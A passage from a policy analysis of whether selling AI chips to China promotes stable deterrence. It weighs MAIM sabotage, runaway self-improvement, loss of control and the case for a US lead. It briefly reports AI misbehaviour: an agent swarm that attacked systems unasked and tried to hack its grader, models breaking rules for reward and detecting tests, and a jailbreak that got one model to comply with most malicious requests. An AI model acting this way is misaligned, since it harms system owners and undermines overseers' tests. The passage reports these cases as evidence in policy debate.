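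Bargaining could also change the effect of a gap. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard agrees not to pursue a more dangerous kind. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a deal can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap. Chip sales could form part of such a bargain, but the H200 licences don't require China to limit its AI development. Chips also suit such a bargain poorly, because the buyer could use them to build the systems it had promised not to build.

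The defender's strongest reply is that enmity should fall as the gap narrows. Losing to a rival only slightly ahead might well be less frightening than losing to one that could dominate the world, as Delaney's argument about the size of the gap implies. In the first model, safety depends on the gap divided by enmity. If the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk stays at 20 percent if enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and disappears if enmity falls to 0.2.

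This reply works only if a small lead stays small. If recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few weeks into lasting dominance, the loser would have as much to fear in a close race as in an unequal one. Enmity would then stay high as the gap closed, and each side would have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety when the two were level.

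## Can equal AI capability deter as nuclear weapons do?

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation with weapons that would survive an attack. Equal AI capability is not itself a threat, so anyone who expects it to deter has to explain how. A country might strike back with AI-enabled weapons or hacking, defend itself so well that an attack would fail, or sabotage its rival's AI before it became dangerous.

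### Striking back

Suppose the United States used better AI to attack China's power grid, communications and data centres at the same time. China could retaliate with AI only if enough of its own AI still worked. A trained model is a set of files, so China could hide copies almost anywhere, but it would need many chips to run them in a large hacking campaign. If those chips sit in a dozen huge data centres, they are as exposed as Wohlstetter's bombers on their airfields. An AI second strike would therefore depend on spreading out chips and their power supply, and a small number of scattered chips might deter better than a much larger number in a few known places.

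Deterrence also requires the other side to know about the threat. A government can display a missile without making it less effective, but a cyberweapon usually depends on a flaw in the enemy's software, which the enemy will repair once it finds out. Attackers can also hide who they are. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that advanced AI could copy another country's coding style and communications, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish.

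Threats of retaliation may still have prevented some cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never defined exactly what would provoke retaliation. But American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so this restraint may have little to do with anyone's AI.

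Tan uses a model of nuclear crises to show how much a second strike matters. Suppose a surprise attack would disarm the enemy with probability π. It costs I to mount, and if it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If I is 1 and D is 100, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about 12 at a 90 percent chance of success, about 100 at 50 percent, and 10,000 at 1 percent. Tan argues that the loser of a race to AGI would have no such protection, because the winner would dominate it in every field. This follows only if AI would also give the winner power over the loser's nuclear weapons.

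Some writers fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding every submarine and mobile launcher, or by running a missile defence that nothing gets through. James Fearon, whose model of preventive war the case about Taiwan draws on, doubts that it would. In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues cite from the Perry World House and RAND collection, he says he thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Delaney adds that a country can make its nuclear command systems hard to hack by disconnecting them from outside networks.

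If Fearon is right, China already has a second strike against an America with better AI, and doesn't need parity. Chinese strategists seem comfortable with this kind of inequality. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, they emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which unequal powers remain vulnerable to each other. If he is wrong, China would need AI good enough to keep its submarines hidden and its command posts working, which is a much narrower requirement than matching the United States in everything.

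Beijing's fear of a disarming strike might matter even if it were unfounded. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government with this fear could become quicker to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis. They also think a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. These risks are a reason to keep China from falling too far behind, though better warning systems might reassure Beijing more than AI chips would.

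### Making an attack fail

A country can also deter by denial, which means convincing an attacker that an attack would fail. In cybersecurity, denial involves using AI to find and repair flaws before an enemy can use them. Such defences survive a first strike fairly well. Once a power company has repaired its software, the repair remains even if an attacker destroys the data centre used to find the flaw.

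Near-equality helps most directly when AI is used for denial. A defender whose models are much worse than the attacker's will miss flaws that the attacker can find. When Anthropic held back Mythos, American firms could use the delay to repair their systems, while a country without a comparable model had to wait for others to publish fixes. But the leading country could share fixes without selling chips.

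Equal AI also doesn't guarantee a balance between attack and defence. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect AI to favour attackers, for example by helping them design new biological weapons. Two countries with identical models might then each be able to devastate the other but not protect themselves. If a surprise attack could also prevent retaliation, both would have a reason to attack first, as do two equally armed countries whose missiles are vulnerable and carry many warheads each.

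Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come closest to describing an AI counterpart to the protected missiles of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy should be useful whether the United States is ahead, level or behind, so it doesn't depend on parity. An opponent could see some of this resilience, such as spare data centres and backup power, but would find the software's quality much harder to judge.

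### How MAIM is meant to work

The best-developed proposal for deterrence in AI is MAIM, which relies on sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published it in March 2025. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent and build weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might overcome nuclear deterrence.
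2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.
3. Rivals are able to stop such a project before it succeeds. It needs enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground, AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.
4. Rivals therefore threaten sabotage. They would start with covert interference and move up, if necessary, to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and attacks on other targets.
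5. Each government expects a bid for dominance to fail and so doesn't make one.

Hendrycks and Khoja explain that under MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, a state would sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project when it saw one, not in reply to an attack. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, although it is closer to prevention if the rival isn't about to attack. Because the sabotage would come before any attack, MAIM doesn't require a second-strike capability in the nuclear sense. The means of sabotage would probably survive an attack anyway, since hackers and missiles don't have to be near an AI data centre.

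MAIM does not require equal AI either. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has little hope of competing with them. A country with mediocre AI could threaten sabotage if it had good spies and long-range missiles.

The MAIM proposal therefore does not directly support selling chips to China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, calls for tighter chip controls, under which governments would track advanced AI chips, license their export and stop smuggling, chiefly to keep the chips away from terrorists and rogue states. It also calls for the United States to make more chips at home, in case it loses access to Taiwan's. Wildeford and Delaney reject much of the case for MAIM but support the paper's proposals on non-proliferation and competitiveness.

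A small gap could still make MAIM less dangerous. A defender of the strategy, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, wrote that if both countries were confident the gap between them would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. The commenter counted stealing a rival's model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. By that logic, selling chips to a rival would remove a reason for sabotage.

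The size of the gap also affects how much damage a saboteur has to do. Delaying the leader by six months would erase a three-month lead but only halve a twelve-month lead. A close rival might therefore be able to rely on hacking, while a distant one might have to use missiles. But a rival that started three months behind would end up three months ahead, and the victim would then have the same reason to attack.

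### Spotting a bid for dominance

MAIM can work only if each country can tell what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt this:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before an intelligence agency has understood them.
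- At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, often at several sites, and China has many of its own.
- Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal from it, so the monitoring can itself raise tensions.

Each country could miss a breakthrough by the other or raise a false alarm. The United States, for instance, might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. Even a small rate of false alarms adds up. If an agency assessed its rival every month and had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 70 percent chance of at least one within five years. Licensed chip sales would help a little, because Washington can count licensed chips more easily than smuggled ones, but it still couldn't tell what the buyer was training.

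The two sides must also agree on what they are trying to prevent. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, objects that this line would leave almost no time to respond. A model that is good at ordinary programming is also likely to be good at AI research, and developers can keep improving it after its main training. A country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

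MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. A country could break the circle by threatening other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but this would look like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. Laws often forbid anything that isn't "reasonable", and people still obey them. But ambiguity about how a country will respond is less of a problem for deterrence than ambiguity about what has happened. Washington hasn't said exactly what it would do if China invaded Taiwan, but everyone would recognise an invasion. By contrast, a laboratory might automate the last tenth of its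 research without outsiders noticing, or even its own managers agreeing that it had.

### Would sabotage work, and where would it stop?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined country. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an earlier version if someone corrupts the current one. Even Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects have continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

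A formal model suggests the same. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage rare. Later versions of the model add repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive attacks.

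Another objection is that giving up an AI project leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the country persists. The country would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to everyone else. This is plausible, but it makes MAIM a way to slow a race rather than a guarantee that nobody can win.

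Sabotage could also start a war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and missiles aimed at data centres on American soil would be even more provocative. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI projects become hard to hack, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

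Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from trying to build superintelligence, and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They are right that Beijing could think of attacking a data centre without an American paper. But if a government openly plans for such attacks and persuades its rival to do the same, the attacks may become easier to order. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr therefore prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

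Delaney estimates a 42 percent chance that China would fear for its power and act on that fear, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down if China attacked. Together, these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI development. They also leave a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that sabotage would lead to an unresolved confrontation between the two countries two times in five.

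MAIM also conflicts with Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of resilience. Sabotage deters only if each country's AI projects stay vulnerable, and Delaney notes that anyone who favours MAIM should want data centres in remote places and less than the strongest cybersecurity. A country that wanted to withstand an attack would do the opposite. The superpowers faced a similar choice over missile defence and agreed to stay vulnerable. Such an agreement would be harder to accept for AI, because weak security also exposes a company to criminals and every other country's spies.

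### How long equality could last

A country that has caught up in AI today may not still be level next year, depending largely on recursive self-improvement. If one country is three months ahead and both countries' AI doubles in ability every six months, on some agreed scale, the leader's AI will always be about 1.4 times as capable.

Now suppose that AI does the research and doubling its ability makes it improve four times as fast. In this simple model, growth eventually becomes infinite. If the leader is T months from that point and its rival is L months behind, the leader's AI is 1 + L/T times as good as its rival's. The table compares the two patterns.

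| Months until the leader's growth peaks | Steady growth, three-month lead | Runaway growth, three-month lead | Runaway growth, two-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| One week | 1.4 | 14 | 3 |

With runaway growth, parity is unstable. Two countries' AI can look almost identical for years, and then a lead of two weeks, too small for any spy to measure, can make one country's AI three times as good as the other's. Each government would have reason to fear that the other would suddenly pull ahead, even if it believed that the two were level.

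Real growth can't become infinite, because shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments would slow it. Once the leader's progress levelled off, its rival would reach the same point three months later. The lead would last only if the leader used those three months to stop the rival from catching up. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Three months is very little time to design, build and deploy a new weapon, but it might be enough for a cyberattack on the rival's data centres.

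A difference in compute would also create a gap between two countries with equal AI capability if AI did all the research, because progress would then be roughly proportional to compute. With the sevenfold American advantage that Rhodium Group expects in 2027 under a looser chip policy, China would need three and a half years to match six months of American progress. With the twelvefold advantage under strict enforcement, it would need six years. Copying and diminishing returns would shorten both periods, perhaps by a lot. Still, chip sales on the scale Washington is considering would not keep the two countries' AI capabilities equal through a fast takeoff.

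If progress is gradual, parity is much easier to keep. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that other countries would then have time to develop and spread their own AI, and would remain roughly equal in military strength. A country doesn't have to lead to stay competitive, because much of the benefit comes from using the technology widely. But a rival's lead would also be less frightening, so China would have less reason to take desperate risks over it. The case for supplying chips is strongest in the intermediate case, a takeoff that lasts a year or several years, when more compute could keep China close to the leader and China would have time to notice that it was falling behind.

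The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which of these scenarios will happen. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may have begun, because AI coding agents are now crucial to building AI. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to more compute for research. Yet China's lag, measured in months, hasn't increased. Wildeford and Delaney put it at about six months in April 2025, and most 2026 estimates range from two to six months. If American labs had entered a self-reinforcing cycle that Chinese labs couldn't match, the gap should have grown.

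But the gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. If AI now improves twice as much in a month as it did in early 2025, a six-month lead is now twice as large in ability. A laboratory that used its best model only for internal research could also pull ahead without affecting the estimates, which cover only released models. Kaplan's finding that algorithms have driven most recent progress adds to the uncertainty, because an algorithm can leak in a day or stay secret for a year.

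### When winning is dangerous too

Everything so far assumes that winning the race would be good for the winner. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is a mistake if the beliefs that lead people to favour it are true: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this.

One reason is that an AI race could lead to war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped Washington would not answer with nuclear weapons. The paper mentions a war game about AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war with the leader. It also argues that no level of secrecy is safe, because China will keep pace with an American project if its spies can get in and may attack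 the project if they can't.

The next danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer constrain what an AI does. Only very rapid improvement would give one country a decisive advantage, and that leaves little time to develop and test methods of control. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Even a successful project might end badly for a democracy, because the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over China.

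Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could knowingly take such a risk. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as loss of control. A government concerned only with its own survival will go ahead.

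The same example shows a weakness in the parity argument that the paper doesn't discuss. If China were so far behind that its chance was only 5 percent, the United States would do better to wait. Selling China enough chips to raise that chance above 10 percent would make racing the better choice again. Parity might still be safer if it made China less likely to attack, but it would increase the pressure on Washington to hurry.

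Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to preventive war. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen something like it, and that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. They worry most about a visible intelligence explosion on one side and about Taiwan, where a race would add to existing tensions. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and regard the H200 sales as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing either. If they are right, an American campaign to win the race could prompt China to start racing.

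Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a graver danger than war or defeat. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also point to systems that have knowingly broken rules to earn a reward in training, and to models that can often detect when someone is testing them. This evidence makes a successful test less reassuring, though it does not prove that a superintelligence would turn on people.

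Parity between states does not by itself reduce this danger. If two countries each build a superintelligence and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a dangerous step and the least cautious one decides for everyone. Neither more chips for China nor parity with the United States would make engineers in either country better at controlling AI.

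A lead doesn't guarantee safety any more than parity does. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this requires a government that wants to use its lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

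Deterrence also works only on someone who can respond to a threat. China can deter the American president, who can order a laboratory to stop. But if the laboratory has lost control of its AI, the president may be unable to stop the AI, and a threat to bomb American cities would not deter it unless it needed them.

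## What do opponents of selling chips say, and how are they answered?

Since parity would not make AI easier to control, many opponents of chip sales want the United States to stay well ahead, so that American companies can be careful without falling behind. They also argue that a lead gives Washington bargaining power, that American chips help China's armed forces and hackers, and that China won't stay dependent on those chips for long.

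### Does a lead buy time for safety?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down for two reasons. First, progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work to build the next generation. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

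But Amodei did not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as arguing that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and that if those projects succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he therefore used his essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

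Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had already set a target for Amodei's company, a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it estimated that tighter controls and less distillation could secure. It warned, as several race models do, that a close race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, it reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also reported that when American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

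The current US lead is shorter than Anthropic's target. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind, and most other estimates that year ranged from two to six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, the twelvefold advantage that Rhodium Group expects in 2027 under strict enforcement would mean a lead of 13 to 26 months, and the sevenfold advantage under a looser policy would mean 10 to 20 months, so loosening would give up three to six months. This rule probably overstates the lead that compute provides, since it implies a lead of 9 to 19 months from the current sixfold advantage, far more than the actual gap between the models.

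In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to slow the industry. One would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, estimated that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

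A lead of two to six months might cover that delay, but not the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible American lead. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the project would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while working to slow China down.

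Lifland's reply weakens the claim that a lead is enough, but it doesn't support selling chips. The fallback plan also needs a lead, and any month of lead lost by loosening export controls would leave one less month for safety work.

The lead might also last longer if an American slowdown slowed China too. The newsletter article *America First* speculates that slowing American laboratories would slow foreign open models as well. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its pace. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after a year, and the slowdown gains six months. If China slows by a quarter because it has fewer American advances to copy, it catches up after two years, and the slowdown gains twelve months.

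Graylin rejects the premise that China would carry on if America slowed down. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he called that belief one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. If he is right, American companies could take more time without first securing a lead, but nobody has tested his claim. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei has since said he would support a pause if it included a verifiable freeze in China. So Amodei and Lifland both think a long slowdown needs China's agreement, but Lifland would have the United States pause before getting it.

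### Would China make a deal only if it were losing?

Some opponents of chip sales think a US lead is also the best way to get China to agree to limits on AI. They argue that China will accept limits only if it expects to lose a race without them, so equal compute should be part of a deal rather than precede it. In an online debate, someone who works on export controls compared this to arms control, where countries disarm under a treaty rather than before talks. Anthropic also expects AI safety discussions to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

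Suppose the United States and China are racing for a prize worth 1. The loser gets nothing, and racing carries a 30 percent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A treaty would remove that risk and let them share the prize. The United States would be willing to give China any share that left the United States no worse off than racing. But China would get nothing if the United States broke the treaty, so China would sign only if it were confident enough that the United States would comply.

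| China's chance of winning a race | What racing is worth to China | Largest share America would offer | Confidence China needs in America's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.44 | 32% |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.58 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 54% |

A China that was further behind would settle for less and need less trust, as the leverage argument predicts. But the United States would also offer less, and at the largest gap it would refuse equal shares. The controls might also damage China's trust. If, for example, they cut China's chance of winning from 40 to 20 percent and its confidence in American promises from 50 to 30 percent, a deal that had been possible would become impossible.

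Roussel and colleagues' model gives the opposite result. In it, a state that is far behind is less willing to pause than an equal. The results differ because the loser in that model gets nothing even if both states pause, so the weaker state has nothing to lose by gambling. Leverage can work only if the deal offers the weaker state something worth having.

Cold War history supports both sides of the debate. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles only once it had nearly caught up with the United States. But in 1987 it agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles after the United States had deployed new ones in Western Europe. The American missiles were useful in that negotiation because Washington was willing to give them up in return, as the treaty required.

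It is less clear that Washington would give up the chip controls. Amodei's plan calls for both coordinating with China and "holding the line on export controls". If the United States will keep the controls whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to agree to anything. Another participant in the online debate noted that when the Biden administration imposed the controls, it had no intention of agreeing to a joint pause, and that the Trump administration is even less inclined to. This person thought the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but that the two countries do not trust each other much.

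The defender of the controls answered that they have already done most of their diplomatic damage since 2022, and that easing them now would not restore trust but would give up the advantage they had gained. The critic countered with the stock market in 2025, which partly recovered after Trump partly withdrew his new tariffs, even though investors knew he might change his mind again. Trust between governments can also recover. China and the United States fought in Korea in the early 1950s, but by 2000 Washington had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

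Beijing reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained in the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to hold the country back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

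These statements don't show that pressure has made Beijing less willing to negotiate, since it would probably denounce the controls even if they were working. In September the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, although Washington was still withholding its best chips. The controls evidently don't rule out cooperation, but a hotline doesn't require either country to limit its AI. The leverage argument is sound in principle, but it will remain untested until Washington offers to trade the controls for something.

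### What would China's armed forces gain?

The evidence that American chips help the Chinese military is fairly direct. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology's study of thousands of public procurement documents. The armed forces are asking for drone swarms that can coordinate attacks, algorithms for targeting satellites, and underwater sensor networks that may be meant to track American submarines. They also want systems that help commanders make decisions, perhaps because Chinese strategists doubt their inexperienced officers.

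China's armed forces benefit from American chips in two ways. They acquire some of the chips themselves, probably through third-party distributors, since Bresnick found no indication that American companies supply the military. They also adopt Chinese AI models that civilian companies trained on American hardware. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the procurement documents.

Bresnick's evidence also suggests that controls have limits. Many of the requests are for fairly small sums, and tasks such as recognising a target in an image often don't need advanced chips. Smugglers could probably supply a military unit that needed a few hundred chips under any US licensing policy. Licensed sales would help China's armed forces mainly by improving the civilian models they use. Bresnick supports stricter controls and better enforcement, but as a way to delay China and give the Pentagon time to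 adapt.

A defender of parity could accept all this, because Chinese AI can't deter the United States unless it makes China's armed forces stronger. But some of these uses would make both countries less safe. Each country needs submarines that can survive a first strike, so better tracking of American submarines could weaken the deterrence parity is supposed to provide. Bresnick warns that using decision systems alongside AI-made fakes could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. A country that sells chips can't choose which of these capabilities the buyer develops.

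In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei also argued that a world with two AI powers might not stay balanced, because even if the two countries' AI were equally good, China might devote more of its talent and money to military uses. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) discusses the essay.

Bauschard criticises Amodei for treating the quality of a country's models as if it were national power. To turn a better model into drones, a country also needs minerals, factories, energy and military units that know how to use the drones. An American lead in models is therefore less threatening to China. But if China can build more drones and ships, the United States might need better AI just to stay level militarily. Parity in models could then leave China militarily stronger, which supporters of mutual deterrence should not want either.

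### Mythos and the argument over hacking

In their April 2026 interview, Patel and Huang debated what would have happened if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first. Patel argued that American firms had a month to fix their software only because China had about a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

Huang replied that China had already passed the threshold of compute that worried Patel. He said it had abundant energy and empty data centres with power already connected, so it could make up for weaker chips by linking four or ten times as many. Patel answered that there was no threshold, because any extra compute is useful. Huang asked him to acknowledge in return that any extra sale was good for American industry.

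Statements from Chinese AI companies support Patel on this. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, as saying in 2025 that limited computing resources were the most severe problem. DeepSeek has made the same complaint. Huang has at least as much reason to play down the controls as these companies have to complain about them.

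Patel pointed out a tension in Huang's position. If Nvidia's chips are so much better than Huawei's that they would win the Chinese market, China can't be just as well off without them. Huang answered that buyers without a better choice take the only one available. This explains why Huawei sells more chips when Nvidia is absent, but it also implies that selling Nvidia's chips would give China more computing power.

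They also disagreed about what kind of product an AI chip is. Patel compared it to enriched uranium, which has peaceful uses but which the United States would not send to a rival. Huang called this a lousy analogy and said the same logic would apply to memory chips and electricity. Patel replied that Washington already restricts the machines for making the most advanced memory. The uranium comparison is poor in one respect, because most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. But the same chip can run a model that writes advertisements or one that breaks into a power company's computers.

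Huang agreed that it would be bad for China to reach the next Mythos first, and proposed dialogue with Chinese researchers and officials so that nobody uses AI for cyberattacks. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* calls this naïve. President Obama tried to agree with Xi on limits to hacking, but by ChinaTalk's account the truce lasted perhaps three months, and in recent years Chinese hackers have broken into American power grids, water utilities and ports. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* adds that countries can more easily agree not to build a capability than not to use it. Chinese companies also often release their models for anyone to download, so even a sincere promise from Beijing would not stop North Korea from using them.

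The danger may not last long, though. ChinaTalk argues that new military technologies are most effective when they first appear, and that defences against AI hacking, such as disconnecting important networks from the internet, are well known. Experience with the Firefox web browser also shows the value of a head start. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025.

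How much a chip sale would matter therefore depends on how long the lead is. If a sale took three months from a six-month lead, American firms would still have a month to repair their software before a Chinese company caught up. If the lead was two months, the same sale could put the Chinese company ahead. Since nobody can measure the lead that precisely, opponents of sales have the stronger argument here.

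### Will China stay dependent, and would it trust the supply?

Opponents also doubt that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a weakness more than a decade ago, before the 2022 controls, and have spent heavily on domestic production since. Bresnick reports that Beijing has told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically. Chinese companies still use American chips for the most demanding work. Bresnick compares this strategy to an investor's portfolio, in which American chips meet China's needs now and domestic ones protect it later.

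Mowshowitz expects Beijing to intervene in Huawei's favour if Nvidia's sales ever threaten Huawei. American chips would then fill the gaps in Chinese production without replacing it. Huang answers that developers rarely change computing platforms. That might be true of companies that are free to choose, but a government that rations H200s can make the choice for them.

ChinaTalk argues that the debate over chip sales distracts from the equipment used to make chips. Without foreign tools, Chinese factories could not produce even the few AI chips they make now. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would apply equipment controls to all of China instead of to named companies, restrict the servicing of machines already there, and press allies to do the same. Thompson would also tighten equipment controls, so supporters and opponents of chip sales could agree on doing that.

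The evidence on dependence therefore favours the opponents, but it weakens Thompson's argument more than the parity argument. Bresnick thinks strict controls would now do little to speed up Chinese chipmaking but would hold back Chinese AI. If so, loosening them would narrow the AI gap between the two countries.

Selling chips to China does little to reassure it if it expects the sales to stop. Bresnick writes that China knows the United States could cut off advanced chips at any time, and that a temporary relaxation does not change this expectation. If Beijing saw a one in four chance each year that Washington would end the sales, it would put the chance of their lasting a four-year presidential term at only 32 percent.

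Washington can't easily take back chips that have already arrived, but their value fades. Suppose sales stopped once China had as much installed compute as the United States. If American compute then doubled every year and China's stayed the same, the United States would have twice as much after one year and eight times as much after three. China's own chip production would narrow the gap somewhat. Even so, a single large shipment would give China a year or two of rough equality, and Beijing would know from the start that it was temporary.

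China can retaliate against a cutoff. When the United States extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms it had already blacklisted, China restricted exports of rare earth metals, and the United States withdrew the rule. Bresnick thinks fear of further rare earth restrictions explains much of the Trump administration's softer policy. If that fear lasts, American promises to keep selling chips are more credible than they look. But it protects China only partially, since it did not stop the United States from restricting rented compute in November 2026.

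Advocates of chip sales can't claim both full reassurance for China and full leverage for the United States. Revocable sales let the United States cut off supply if China becomes more threatening, but for that reason they do little to reassure Beijing. A binding promise to keep supplying chips would reassure Beijing more, but Washington would lose the leverage that opponents of sales value.

### How near is transformative AI?

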